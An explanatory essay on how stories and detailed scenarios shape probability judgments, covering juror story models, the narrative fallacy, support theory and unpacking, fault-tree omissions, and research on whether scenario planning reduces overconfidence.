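To build the story, a juror combines the testimony with knowledge of how similar events usually go and of what a complete story contains. People expect an event that gives someone a goal, an action that follows from the goal, and the action's consequences. If the testimony leaves out one of these, the juror notices the gap and fills it by inference. Suppose witnesses say that a man lost his job on Monday and that his employer's warehouse burned down on Tuesday. Many jurors will assume that he was angry, even though nobody has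 testified that he was.

At the end of the trial, the judge explains the possible verdicts. Each verdict has conditions about who did what, in what state of mind and in what circumstances. The juror then compares the story with these conditions. For example, one condition for self-defence is that the defendant was unable to escape, and a story in which he was pinned against a wall may meet it. If the story does not meet every condition for a guilty verdict beyond reasonable doubt, the juror should acquit.

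A juror's confidence depends partly on how well the story matches the verdict and how coherent the story is. A coherent story is complete, does not contradict itself and resembles things that happen in the real world. Confidence falls if another coherent story is available. Later accounts of the model add coverage, or how much of the evidence the story explains. These conditions may be easier to meet for someone who has heard little evidence, because there is less to explain and less that could contradict the story.

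In earlier interviews, jurors who chose different verdicts had built different stories but understood the verdicts in the same way. Jurors also tended to "recognize" sentences that fitted their story, including some they had never heard at the trial. But they might have chosen a verdict first and made up a story to justify it. In an experiment also reported in 1988, Pennington and Hastie tested whether stories influence verdicts by varying how easy each side's story was to build.

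They played 130 students a recording of 100 statements from a real murder trial, 50 for the prosecution followed by 50 for the defence. The students then chose a verdict of murder or not guilty. Each side's statements came either in the order the events had happened (story order) or in the order witnesses had described them at the trial (witness order). The table gives the share of students who voted guilty.

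| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All the students heard the same evidence, but the conviction rate was 47 percentage points higher when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order than when only the defence's was. In later experiments, the ease of building a story affected verdicts even though jurors in every group remembered the evidence equally well. This suggests that the students' verdicts didn't differ only because they remembered less of the evidence given in witness order.

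The students who heard both sides in story order were more confident than the others, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this. They took it as a sign that the strength of the other side's story matters, but under their model a coherent rival story should lower confidence. Perhaps students felt surer of their choice when they could compare two clear stories.

The students listened to a short recording and did not discuss the case, so these percentages are a poor guide to how real juries decide. They may be a better guide to how someone judges a scenario when reading it alone. A scenario normally puts one side's evidence in story order, while the opposing evidence remains scattered across other reports.

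### Taleb's narrative fallacy

In *The Black Swan* (2007), Taleb argued that people can hardly look at a series of facts without adding an explanation. Explanations connect facts and make them easier to remember. This habit becomes the narrative fallacy when it makes people think they understand events better than they do.

Taleb bases his argument on how hard information is to store. Someone can describe 1,000 coin tosses that alternate between heads and tails in one short sentence, but would have to write down 1,000 random tosses one by one. A story reduces history to a few connected steps. If chance played a large part in what happened, the storyteller has to leave much of it out, so the story makes the world look more orderly than it is. The omissions include what Taleb calls "black swans", rare and unexpected events that have huge effects.

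Suppose 1,000 fund managers each have a 50% chance of beating the market in any year. About 31 of them will beat it five years in a row by luck alone. A magazine profile of one of the 31 might attribute her success to her patience and her early career in insurance. Both details may be true, but the profile does not mention the patient managers who failed, so readers cannot tell whether patience helped.

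The narrative fallacy is harder to identify than the conjunction fallacy, because many causal stories are true. The conjunction fallacy breaks a law of probability, whatever the facts turn out to be. To show that someone has committed the narrative fallacy, a critic needs evidence that the person's explanation is weaker than it seems, such as a failure to predict new cases.

People can commit the conjunction fallacy without telling a story. The students who bet on the longer sequence of dice rolls did so before the rolls had happened.

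The narrative fallacy can also occur alone. Suppose a woman reads the biography of an entrepreneur and concludes that his refusal to compromise made his company succeed. She correctly remembers that she once gave the company almost no chance, and she accepts that nobody could have foreseen its success. She has not judged any combination of events more likely than one of its parts. Her mistake is to think she knows why the company succeeded when she has not asked how many equally stubborn entrepreneurs failed.

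Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to exaggerate how predictable it was or how confidently one predicted it. Suppose a man estimates a 40% chance of rain on his sister's wedding day, and it rains. A month later he remembers having said 70%. His mistake is misremembering his own forecast, whereas the narrative fallacy involves explaining an event and the conjunction fallacy involves comparing a combination with one of its parts.

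The narrative fallacy and hindsight bias often occur together, since a neat explanation makes an event look predictable. In *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*, Taleb (2004) even used the name "hindsight bias" for the way people retain information that fits a compressed narrative.

Although the narrative fallacy concerns the past, it affects forecasts because people use past events to judge what could happen next. Someone who believes that careless mortgage lending fully explains the last banking crisis will probably find a scenario convincing if it starts with careless lending, and may pay less attention to one that starts with a cyberattack.

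### Confidence and the amount of evidence

Daniel Kahneman took up Taleb's idea in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He argued that people's confidence depends mainly on the coherence of the story they can make from the information they have. The amount and quality of that information matter much less, because people rarely think about what is missing. He described an experiment on legal disputes in which participants who heard only one side, and knew it, were more confident than those who heard both. This is compatible with the results of the mock trial, where every student heard both sides and only the order varied.

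In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) tested what happens when a story contains no relevant evidence. They told 1,500 people that analysts had rated several imaginary companies as good or bad, and asked them to estimate each company's share of good ratings. Participants learned one analyst's opinion of each company, either alone or with a short story that supported it. For half of the companies, the researchers then revealed that the analyst had been talking about a different company, so participants should have ignored the opinion.

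An irrelevant opinion moved estimates by about one percentage point on its own and by 4.2 points when it came with a story. Participants were also more confident after the irrelevant stories, although their estimates were further from the correct answer. Neutral stories had no detectable extra effect, so the effect seems to depend on whether a story makes the company look good or bad.

A shift of about four points is small, but the stories were short and everyone knew they were irrelevant. In another version of the experiment, the effect remained even though participants learned before seeing the information that it was irrelevant. Roughly a third of the average effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them. Readers may therefore be unable to correct fully for a story's influence, and some will not realize they need to.

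### Absorption in a story

Readers can also become so absorbed in a story that they stop looking for faults in it. Green and Brock called this absorption "transportation" in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). They measured it by asking readers how vividly they pictured the events, how strongly the story affected them and how much their minds wandered.

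In three of their experiments, students read a nine-page true story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The students then estimated how often a fatal stabbing happens in the United States, choosing from eight options that ranged from every ten minutes to every month. They also chose from eight options for how likely a fatal stabbing was at a mall in Ohio.

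In the largest of these experiments, with 274 students, the more absorbed half had an average combined score of 11.6 on the two questions, compared with 10.8 for the less absorbed half. The difference is less than one answer option across both questions, but it went in the same direction in all three experiments. A single murder is almost no evidence of how common such murders are, and the story contained no claim about how common they are.

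These results do not prove that absorption raised the estimates. People who already feared violence, for example, might have found the story more absorbing. To check for this, Green and Brock asked 50 students about their beliefs several weeks before the students read the story. Those beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became. Absorption predicted changes in their views on psychiatric patients and on whether the world is just, but Green and Brock do not report the same result for estimates of violence.

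In a fourth experiment, Green and Brock varied how absorbed readers became. They gave 165 students a story about a starving boy and his dog, stranded on an ice floe, who refuse to harm each other. Some students read it normally, while others looked for words too hard for a fourth grader. Those who looked for hard words were less absorbed, scoring 59 on a scale from 15 to 105, compared with 64 for those who read normally. They also agreed less with the story's ideas about loyalty and friendship, averaging 4.65 out of 7 compared with 4.86. Students who had read an unrelated story or none at all averaged 4.50. This is better evidence that absorption makes a story more persuasive, but the questions were mostly about values, not about how likely something was.

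One reason may be that absorbed readers are less critical. In the second experiment, 69 students went back through the murder story and circled anything that rang false. The more absorbed students circled about four passages on average and the less absorbed more than ten. But noticing such passages may also have kept some students from becoming absorbed. In a later review, Green and Appel (2024) list reduced resistance to persuasion among the processes that absorption may cause.

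Describing the story as fiction made little difference. In the experiments with the murder story, many students forgot whether it was supposed to be true. But in the experiment with the boy and his dog, nearly all the students remembered, and those who thought the story was fiction were influenced as much as those who thought it was history. So a note at the start of a scenario saying that it is only an illustration may do little to limit its influence.

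### What people remember a day later

Stories also influence beliefs for longer than statistics do. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) found that the average effect of statistics on beliefs faded by 73% within a day, compared with 32% for stories.

A 2022 version of the paper by Graeber and colleagues describes the main experiment, in which 985 people considered three imaginary products. They received a statistic about one product, a story about another and no information about the third, then estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review of each product was positive. A statistic might be that four out of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. A story described a single review, such as one by a restaurant customer who complained of stale fish and a rude waiter. Without a statistic or story, the best estimate was 50%, so the researchers measured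 how far people's estimates moved from 50%.

| Type of information | Change in estimate at once | Change remaining after a day | People who recalled its type and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 points | 5.6 points | 27% |
| Story | 18.3 points | 12.3 points | 61% |

At first, people changed their beliefs slightly more in response to statistics than to stories, and both changes were close to what the evidence justified. By the next day, a story about one review had more than twice as much influence as a statistic that usually covered many reviews. Most people had forgotten the statistic, and only 7% could recall it exactly. Those who remembered what kind of information they had received, and whether it was good or bad, showed almost no difference between stories and statistics.

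Graeber and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to interference between similar memories. People can easily confuse a figure about one product with a figure about another, but they are unlikely to associate a story about a rude waiter with a bicycle. The advantage of stories grew as the number of products increased. The effect of statistics also lasted longer when people imagined a typical review as they read them, although this did not change their initial estimates.

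The experiment lasted only one day, and forecasts differ from product reviews. Still, someone who reads a vivid scenario and a table of past frequencies together will probably remember the scenario better. If they make an estimate a week later, they may give the table too little weight, even if they fully understood it.

### When a story is a good guide

Stories can also help people decide what to do. *Conviction Narrative Theory*, by Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett, describes how people choose under "radical uncertainty", when they cannot list all the possible outcomes or give them probabilities. In this account, people adopt a story that seems to explain the situation, use it to imagine where a choice would lead, and decide by how they feel about that future. Tuckett and Nikolic had already argued in *The role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty* (2017)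 that such stories help people find opportunities and feel convinced enough to act on them.

Someone thinking of leaving an office job to open a bakery cannot look up the probability that in ten years she will be glad she did. She would never decide if she waited for reliable probabilities, but she can imagine the early mornings, the regular customers and the debts, and compare them with ten more years at the office.

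Researchers disagree about whether this requires a new theory of decisions. *Narratives, Probabilities, and the Currency of Thought*, Johnson's reply to 13 objections, maintains that people under radical uncertainty think in narratives rather than probabilities. But *Psychological frameworks augment even classical decision theories* (2023) points out that classical theories assume very little about psychology, so they need not conflict with this account. The baker could use a story to reach her decision and still choose as if she had assigned probabilities to the outcomes.

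Even if the theory is right about how people decide, a convincing story may be unlikely to come true. Adding a wealthy investor might make the bakery story more convincing, but not more probable. The theory is also more useful for plans than for forecasts. The baker's conviction may help her keep going through a bad winter, and so make her story more likely to come true, whereas a reader's conviction that a distant government will fall has no effect on whether it does.

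Coherence can be evidence for a story when separate sources support its parts. Suppose a detective thinks there is a 10% chance that a red van was parked outside a house during a burglary. A witness would report the van 80% of the time if it was there, and 10% of the time by mistake if it was not. In 1,000 such cases, the van would be there in 100, and two independent witnesses would both report it in 64 of those. They would both report it by mistake in nine of the other 900. If both witnesses report the van, the chance that it was there is 64 out of 73 (64 + 9), or about 88%.

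If the second witness only repeats what the first one said, their agreement adds no evidence. They would both report the van in 80 of the 100 cases in which it was there and 90 of the 900 in which it was not, so if they report it, the chance that it was there is only 47%. Their statements would agree just as well if the witnesses were independent, but they would then be much stronger evidence.

The events in a story about the future usually agree because one writer chose them to fit together, so their agreement is weak evidence for the story, like testimony from a witness who repeats what another said. A contradiction is a good reason to reject the story as written, but a lack of contradictions shows only that the story could happen.

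Other evidence may still support parts of the story. Take a scenario in which a town's only hospital closes within five years. The hospital's published accounts show a large deficit, and a separate survey finds that a third of its nurses plan to leave. Either source could have shown that the hospital was healthy, so their agreement is good evidence that it is in trouble. In the scenario, the government then refuses to help and the hospital closes before the next election. If the only reason to believe these later steps is that they follow naturally from the earlier ones, the evidence that the hospital is in trouble now should not make readers equally confident that it will close.

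Readers can check this by asking what evidence they would have for each event without the rest of the story, and whether the same facts would fit a different ending. The deficit and the departing nurses might also lead to a merger with another hospital, or to a government rescue just before the election. In a trial, a fingerprint or a witness may rule out one of two coherent stories. No such evidence exists yet about the hospital's future, so the coherence of the closure story is not a reason to think a merger or a rescue less likely.

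## Why listing the ways an event could happen raises its judged probability

A hospital might close because the government refuses to help it, too many of its nurses leave or a flood ruins the building. People who read this list often think closure more likely than people who are asked only whether the hospital will close, although both groups are judging the same event. Psychologists use the term "unpacking" for replacing the description of an event with a list of the ways it could happen.

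Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained the effect of unpacking in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. A description's support is the strength of the evidence and reasons people see for it. Naming a possibility can add support by reminding people of something they had overlooked or drawing their attention to something they already knew.

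### How support becomes a probability

In the theory, people judge the probability of A against its alternative B by comparing the support, s, for each description:

Judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose only three things could close a ferry within five years: a new bridge, the loss of its subsidy or the bankruptcy of its operator. Whichever happens first will close it, so it can close in only one way. One group of people reads only that the ferry might close. If closing has a support of 35 and staying open has 65, they put the chance of closure at 35 / (35 + 65), or 35%.

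A second group judges the chance that a bridge will close the ferry. The bridge has a support of 20, staying open has 65, and "closing for some other reason" has perhaps 15, so the judged probability is 20 / (20 + 65 + 15), or 20%. The 15 covers both the subsidy and the bankruptcy, because nobody has named them. When two more groups each judge one of those routes, each route gets a support of 20 and a probability of 20%. The three probabilities total 60%, although the three routes together are the same event that the first group put at 35%.

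This is subadditivity, which means judging an event less probable than the sum of the judgments given to its separate, mutually exclusive parts.

A single estimate for the whole list should rise less. In a later version of the theory, the support for a list lies between the support for the bare description and the total for the parts, in this case between 35 and 60. If the support for staying open remains 65, people who read all three routes together should judge the chance of closure to be between 35% and 48%, since 60 / (60 + 65) is 48%. Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If a list of reasons why the ferry might survive raises the support for staying open from 65 to 90, the judged chance of closure falls from 35% to 28%.

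In the conjunction fallacy, the added detail narrows the event. "The ferry will close because its operator goes bankrupt" excludes the other two kinds of closure, so the estimate should fall. Listing all three routes doesn't narrow the event, so the estimate should stay the same. People can also be subadditive without breaking the conjunction rule for any one route. Each route to closure had a 20% chance, below the 35% for closure overall, so the contradiction appears only when someone adds the routes up. The forecasters in Istanbul, as a group, did break the conjunction rule, because some gave one route to a suspension of relations a higher probability than others gave to a suspension of any kind.

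### Diagnoses and prognoses

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on 59 junior doctors at Stanford. They described a 22-year-old actress with pain in the lower right side of her abdomen. Half the doctors estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, an ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, which also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All the doctors knew she had only one condition and that their figures should add up to 100%.

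Doctors given the short list assigned "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Those given the long list assigned the same possibilities a total of 69%, counting the three extra diagnoses and the new "none of the above". This left less for the other diagnoses, and the average for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. The doctors surely knew about appendicitis, but they gave it too little weight when it wasn't listed.

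Forgetting is even less likely to explain the next result. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man, in hospital after a heart attack, to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
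| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the total should have been 100%. The physicians knew that a patient might live for longer or shorter than the period in the question, but they seem to have given too much weight to that period and too little to the others.

To test whether people simply overrate whatever they are asked about, or take the question as a hint that the outcome is likely, the researchers gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half judged the chance that the man would survive his stay in hospital, and the other half judged the chance that he would die there. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. If the students had overrated whatever the question mentioned, the total should have been well above 100%. Support theory predicts a total of 100% for two complementary descriptions, because both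 judgments compare the same two amounts of support.

That prediction sometimes fails. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, found conditions in which judgments of complementary possibilities total less than 100%. For example, some people judged the probability that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, while others judged the probability that gasoline freezes at the lower temperature. Most people know little that would support either statement, so they may give a low probability to whichever one they judge. The formula cannot produce this result because its two probabilities always add up to 100%, even when both statements have very little support.

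Unpacking can change decisions as well as estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues asked another 148 medical students whether to order a brain scan for a journalist with lupus, a fever and a headache. All the students read that many diagnoses were possible. When the only example was sinusitis, which doctors don't normally investigate with a scan, 20% recommended one. When the examples also included four more serious conditions, 32% did.

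### Causes missing from a list

Sixteen years before support theory, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied what happens when a list leaves out causes (*Fault Trees*, 1978). A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to assess how a complex system might fail, with the possible causes sorted into branches. The researchers drew one for a car that fails to start. Its main branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems".

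One group of experienced mechanics imagined 100 cases in which a car would not start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch of a tree diagram of possible causes. Another group did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches.

Any cause without its own branch belongs under "all other problems". Suppose mechanics with the full tree put 30 cases under the three branches missing from the shorter tree and 10 under "all other problems". Mechanics with the shorter tree should then put 40 under "all other problems". If they put only 20 there, they have to spread the other 20 over the branches they can see, and will overestimate how often the battery is the cause. *Fault Trees* reports that people were quite insensitive to what was missing.

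Splitting a branch into two made it seem more important, but adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects. This suggests that a cause's judged probability rises most when the cause has its own branch, and so gets its own estimate, while describing it at greater length may do little. In the ferry example, likewise, the three separate estimates added up to more than any single estimate for the list.

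Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three reasons people might underestimate "all other problems". The missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's cover story was and separately observed which causes people could think of.

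A reader could reasonably trust the tree if an experienced engineer had drawn it, but would still underestimate any causes it omitted. According to *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased by missing branches, but they did not adjust fully either.

### Lists that make an event seem less likely

Listing examples does not always raise a probability estimate. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, compared descriptions such as "a European country" with lists such as "England, France, or some other European country". Listing typical examples had no effect on the estimates, and listing atypical ones lowered them.

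*Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* describes research in which people rated death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" as less likely than death from "a disease". Both descriptions cover every disease, so the estimates should have been equal.

Sloman and colleagues had predicted this because they assumed that people interpret a category narrowly, in terms of its typical members. When asked about death from "a disease", people may think mainly of heart disease and cancer. The list directs their attention to less common causes of death, and the words "any other disease" may not remind them of cancer. Naming typical examples would make little difference, because people were already thinking of them. The 1994 version of support theory cannot explain either finding, because it implies that a list should generally have more support than the description it replaces.

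The physicians' results still stand, but most of them come from people who estimated several possibilities separately or judged one part of a range. Participants in the study by Sloman and colleagues gave one estimate for a list that ended in a catch-all, which is closer to how a report might mention several ways a bank could fail. If the report names only a forged licence and a fire in the vault, readers may think failure less likely than if it had named no causes.

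### The Cuban missile crisis

Unpacking also affects how likely people think it was that past events would have turned out differently. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) studied how professional observers of world politics reason about history. Experts who believed strongly in a general law that explained past events, and who preferred explanations that settled the matter, were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly taken a different course. For instance, someone convinced that nuclear weapons always deter war might say that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was never going to end in war.

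Tetlock and Lebow also had experts consider different ways the missile crisis could have ended. Many experts surprised themselves when they worked through the implications of particular what-ifs, so their answers did not depend entirely on their theories. But the more effort experts put into exploring alternatives, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many of them.

Suppose a historian puts the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end peacefully at 90%, which leaves 10% for war. She then considers an American air strike, a battle at sea, an invasion of Cuba and a Soviet move against Berlin, and gives each an 8% chance of being the event that started a war. These add up to 32%, which brings the total to 122%, so she has to revise at least one of her estimates. The total doesn't show which one is wrong. Thinking about the four routes may have helped her see that 90%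 was too high, or it may have led her to exaggerate each danger.

Tetlock and Lebow define good judgment as balancing the two sets of intuitions rather than trusting either alone. The historian should therefore ask both why the crisis ended peacefully and how it might not have, then adjust her answers until they are consistent.

### How to tell which estimate is wrong

As with the two flood forecasts, the gap between the ferry estimates does not show which of them is wrong. The true chance of closure could be 35%, 60% or some other figure.

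Past frequencies can help to check such estimates. If 70 of 200 similar ferries closed within five years, 35% is a reasonable estimate. In Tel Aviv, the average estimate for each of the four outcomes was higher than the frequency in published studies. The patient had no complications, so he might well have had a better chance than most of living another ten years, but that could not also make him more likely than most to die in hospital.

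An estimate made without listing the ways an event could happen can be wrong too. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* that people overestimate how often rare causes of death occur and underestimate how often common ones do. If forecasts show the same pattern, unpacking will replace one estimate that is too low with several that are too high. Suppose an event can happen in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a 3% chance, for a true probability of 30%. People might put the whole event at 25% and each of the ten ways at 5%, for a total of 50%. Lichtenstein and colleagues also found that people exaggerate some specific causes and underestimate others that are equally common, so no single correction will suit every list.

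Adding up the estimates for exclusive outcomes is a useful check when nobody has records of similar cases. Even without data on heart patients, the 164% total in Tel Aviv proves that the physicians' estimates were too high overall. Scenario exercises can produce inflated totals in the same way. Dividing each figure by 1.64 would bring the total to 100% and reduce the chance of living more than ten years from 69% to 42%, but this assumes that the physicians overestimated every outcome in the same proportion. The check also requires a complete set of outcomes. The ferry's three routes total only 60%, so the error appears only after adding the 65% chance of staying open, which brings the total to 125%. Even if the total is exactly 100%, the individual estimates may be wrong.

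Researchers can also score forecasts against what happens, though this requires many questions with known outcomes. Suppose one group answers 100 bare questions and says 35% each time, while another sees the same events with their causes listed and says 60%. If 50 of the events happen, the first group's estimates are too low and the second's are too high. Their average squared errors are 0.27 and 0.26, so the detailed questions produced slightly better forecasts, but answering 50% every time would have been better still, with an error of 0.25.

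When an event has no close precedents, a forecaster can at least consider both outcomes in similar detail. Redelmeier and colleagues advise clinicians to compare possibilities this way, and suggest that listing specific alternatives to a favoured diagnosis may reduce overconfidence. Someone who has listed three ways the ferry could close should also list the ways it could keep running, such as a new operator, higher fares or a delay to the bridge.

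## Whether several scenarios reduce overconfidence

Planners often write a full story for each of several futures, rather than listing the ways a ferry could close or keep running, and then check their plans against all the stories. Companies and governments call this scenario planning. The oil company Shell took it up in the late 1960s, and other companies became interested after Shell responded well to the 1973 jump in oil prices. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using it, according to a survey cited in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014).

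Supporters of scenario planning often say that it reduces overconfidence. A single scenario can make its ending seem too likely. Adding others with different endings should weaken that effect and lead people to expect a wider range of outcomes.

A person can expect a wider range of outcomes without feeling less confident. Suppose a planner is 90% sure that a town of 50,000 people will have between 48,000 and 52,000 in ten years. She reads one scenario about a factory closing and another about a housing boom, and widens her range to between 40,000 and 60,000. She is now less certain of the population, but she may feel more confident in her forecast because she has thought about it more.

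A wider range is not always a better forecast. A common scoring rule for 90% ranges adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the true figure falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If the town ends up with 51,000 people, the planner's narrow range scores 4,000 and her wide one 20,000. If it ends up with 58,000, the narrow range scores 124,000 and the wide one still scores 20,000. Most people's ranges are too narrow, so widening them will usually help, but widening a range that is already wide enough makes it less useful.

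### Considering the opposite

The best evidence for using several scenarios comes from experiments in which people thought about more than one answer or outcome. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and had them estimate how likely they were to be right. Confidence matched accuracy better when people first wrote down reasons for and against both answers. A second experiment suggested that only the reasons against the chosen answer helped.

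Lord, Lepper and Preston called this strategy "considering the opposite" in a 1984 paper. They gave people research on whether the death penalty deters murder. People tend to rate a study more highly if it supports what they already believe, and asking them to be fair and unbiased made little difference. It helped more to ask them whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

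When a question has only two possible answers, a second explanation might cancel out the first. Hirt and Markman therefore used questions with more possible answers. In one experiment, 307 students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, whose test answers gave no sign of whether people who take risks make better firefighters. Some students explained why risk-takers might do better, why they might do worse or why taking risks might make no difference. Others explained two of these or none. All the students then rated the relationship from 1 (risk-takers do much worse) to 13 (risk-takers do much better).

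| What the students explained | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2 |
| Why risk-takers might do worse | 5.9 |
| Why it might make no difference | 8.1 |
| Why risk-takers might do better | 10.1 |
| Any two of the three | 8.2 to 8.9 |

Explaining a second possibility removed the effect of explaining the first, whichever two the students explained. If students had averaged the two, those who explained "worse" and "no difference" should have given lower ratings than those who explained "better" and "no difference", but the two groups' ratings were about the same. When students gave reasons for their ratings, they mentioned the possibilities they had explained and those they had not about equally often. Hirt and Markman conclude that explaining a second possibility makes people consider further alternatives for themselves.

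The alternative could even be a win for the same team. In another experiment, students read about two high-school football teams that were about to play each other. Those who explained both a narrow and a convincing win by one team favoured that team less than those who explained only a convincing win.

These results are encouraging, but the students who explained two possibilities about firefighters were as confident in their ratings as those who explained one or none. Their ratings also only returned to the level of students who had explained nothing, and those students thought risk-takers did slightly better even though the evidence was evenly balanced.

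### Writing scenarios and reading them

Studies of writing scenarios and studies of reading them have had different results, possibly because a writer has to work out how each future could come about, while a reader can skim any story that seems far-fetched.

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, had MBA students choose a business problem and give ranges for figures such as profit margins or market share. Their ranges were wider after they had worked with scenarios. Schoemaker suggests that the conjunction fallacy counteracts overconfidence here, because it leads people to take seriously a detailed future that they would otherwise have been too sure of themselves to consider. But he had no comparison group, so some students might have widened their ranges just because they thought about the problem twice.

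Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 students one scenario, two scenarios or none, then asked them to forecast figures such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago over the next 50 years. Students who read a scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one. The number and type of scenarios did affect how uncertain students were about the figures, which Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished from their confidence in the forecasts.

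*When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) reports that two other studies also found that reading scenarios made people more confident. In one of them, by Schnaars and Topol, people forecast sales after reading an optimistic, a pessimistic and a middle scenario, which made them more confident but no more accurate. Readers may feel better informed after reading several stories, even contradictory ones.

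Goodwin and colleagues cite research in which people who wrote their own scenarios found them more plausible and were less overconfident. This doesn't establish that people should write their own, because the studies of writers and readers also differed in other ways. Schoemaker's students, for example, chose problems they knew, whereas few psychology students know much about murder rates in Chicago.

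Scenario planning may have other benefits. According to Phadnis and colleagues, an experiment by Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning made students' choices depend less on how a problem was worded. The students also thought they had made better decisions, but this is weak evidence that they had, since people can be more satisfied with a decision that is no better.

### Best and worst cases

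Organizations often pair a best-case scenario with a worst-case one, hoping readers will keep both in mind. Goodwin and colleagues tested this with 68 business students, who forecast demand for six phones and tablets from graphs of the previous 20 weeks. The researchers had generated the figures at random around an average of 125 units, so the best forecast for every product was 125.

One group saw only the graphs, while the others also read two short scenarios for each product. For one phone, the optimistic scenario mentioned favourable economic conditions and the pessimistic one mentioned a dispute with a supplier. Some students read mildly worded scenarios and others read strongly worded ones.

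| What the students saw | Average error in forecasts |
|---|---|
| Graphs only | 16.9 units |
| Graphs and mild scenarios | 24.3 units |
| Graphs and strong scenarios | 23.4 units |

Forecasting software that used the same graphs had an average error of 10.7 units. All three groups of students greatly underestimated how much demand varied, and the scenarios made no clear difference to this.

The scenarios seem to have done harm by making students rely even more on the latest figure in the graph. For the products with steadier demand, the forecasts of students with scenarios rose by about 15 units for every 10 units that the latest figure was above the average, compared with about 11 for students without scenarios. Goodwin and colleagues think students paid attention to the scenario that matched the latest figure and discounted the other one. Students still rated the scenarios above 4 out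 of 5 for usefulness.

The experiment was an unfavourable test of scenarios, because demand was random and nothing in the stories could help predict it. A real dispute with a supplier could be a good reason to lower a forecast. But the effects of two opposite stories with no useful information should at least have cancelled out.

Seeing a worst case can also change how people see the best case. In two experiments reported in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019), people forecast product demand and a stock market index, assuming that a particular scenario would come true. If they had also seen the opposite scenario, their forecasts were more extreme and they were more confident in them. For example, someone might forecast sales of 130 units after reading only the best case, but 140 after reading the worst case as well. This could help a planner who uses the best-case and worst-case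 forecasts as the ends of a range that would otherwise be too narrow, but it would mislead one who needs to know what would happen in the best case.

### Ignoring one's own worst case

People can also ignore a scenario they wrote themselves. The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks have usually taken longer than planned. In a study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), students predicted that they would finish their theses in 34 days on average, or 49 days if everything went as badly as possible. They took about 56 days.

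Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) investigated whether thinking about what could go wrong reduces overconfidence. They found that people based their predictions on optimistic scenarios and disregarded pessimistic ones, including those they had just come up with. A student might describe losing her notes and falling ill, then still predict that she will finish on her planned date.

Writing a second scenario is not enough if the writer treats the first as the plan and the second as an exercise. It would be safer to start with how long similar tasks have taken and then ask whether there is a good reason to expect this one to differ.

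### Experts and long-term investments

Most of these experiments used students, but scenario planning is mainly for people who make long-term decisions in their own field. Phadnis and colleagues studied three workshops at American transport agencies, which were deciding how to invest in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners.

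Before the workshop, the experts judged each proposed investment and stated how confident they were. Each expert then read about one scenario, watched a video about it and discussed it in a group. They judged the investments again, then learned about the other scenarios and how other groups had rated the same investments under those scenarios. They judged the investments a third time at the end of the day.

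Seeing several scenarios changed many judgments but barely changed overall confidence. At a workshop for a seaport, 198 of 285 judgments changed, while average confidence was 81.1% before and 81.4% afterwards. At a workshop for a state transport department, experts were "highly certain" of 46% of their judgments both before and after.

This doesn't show whether the experts were overconfident, because nobody will know for decades which investments were wise. Some may have rightly become more confident and others less, which would leave the average unchanged.

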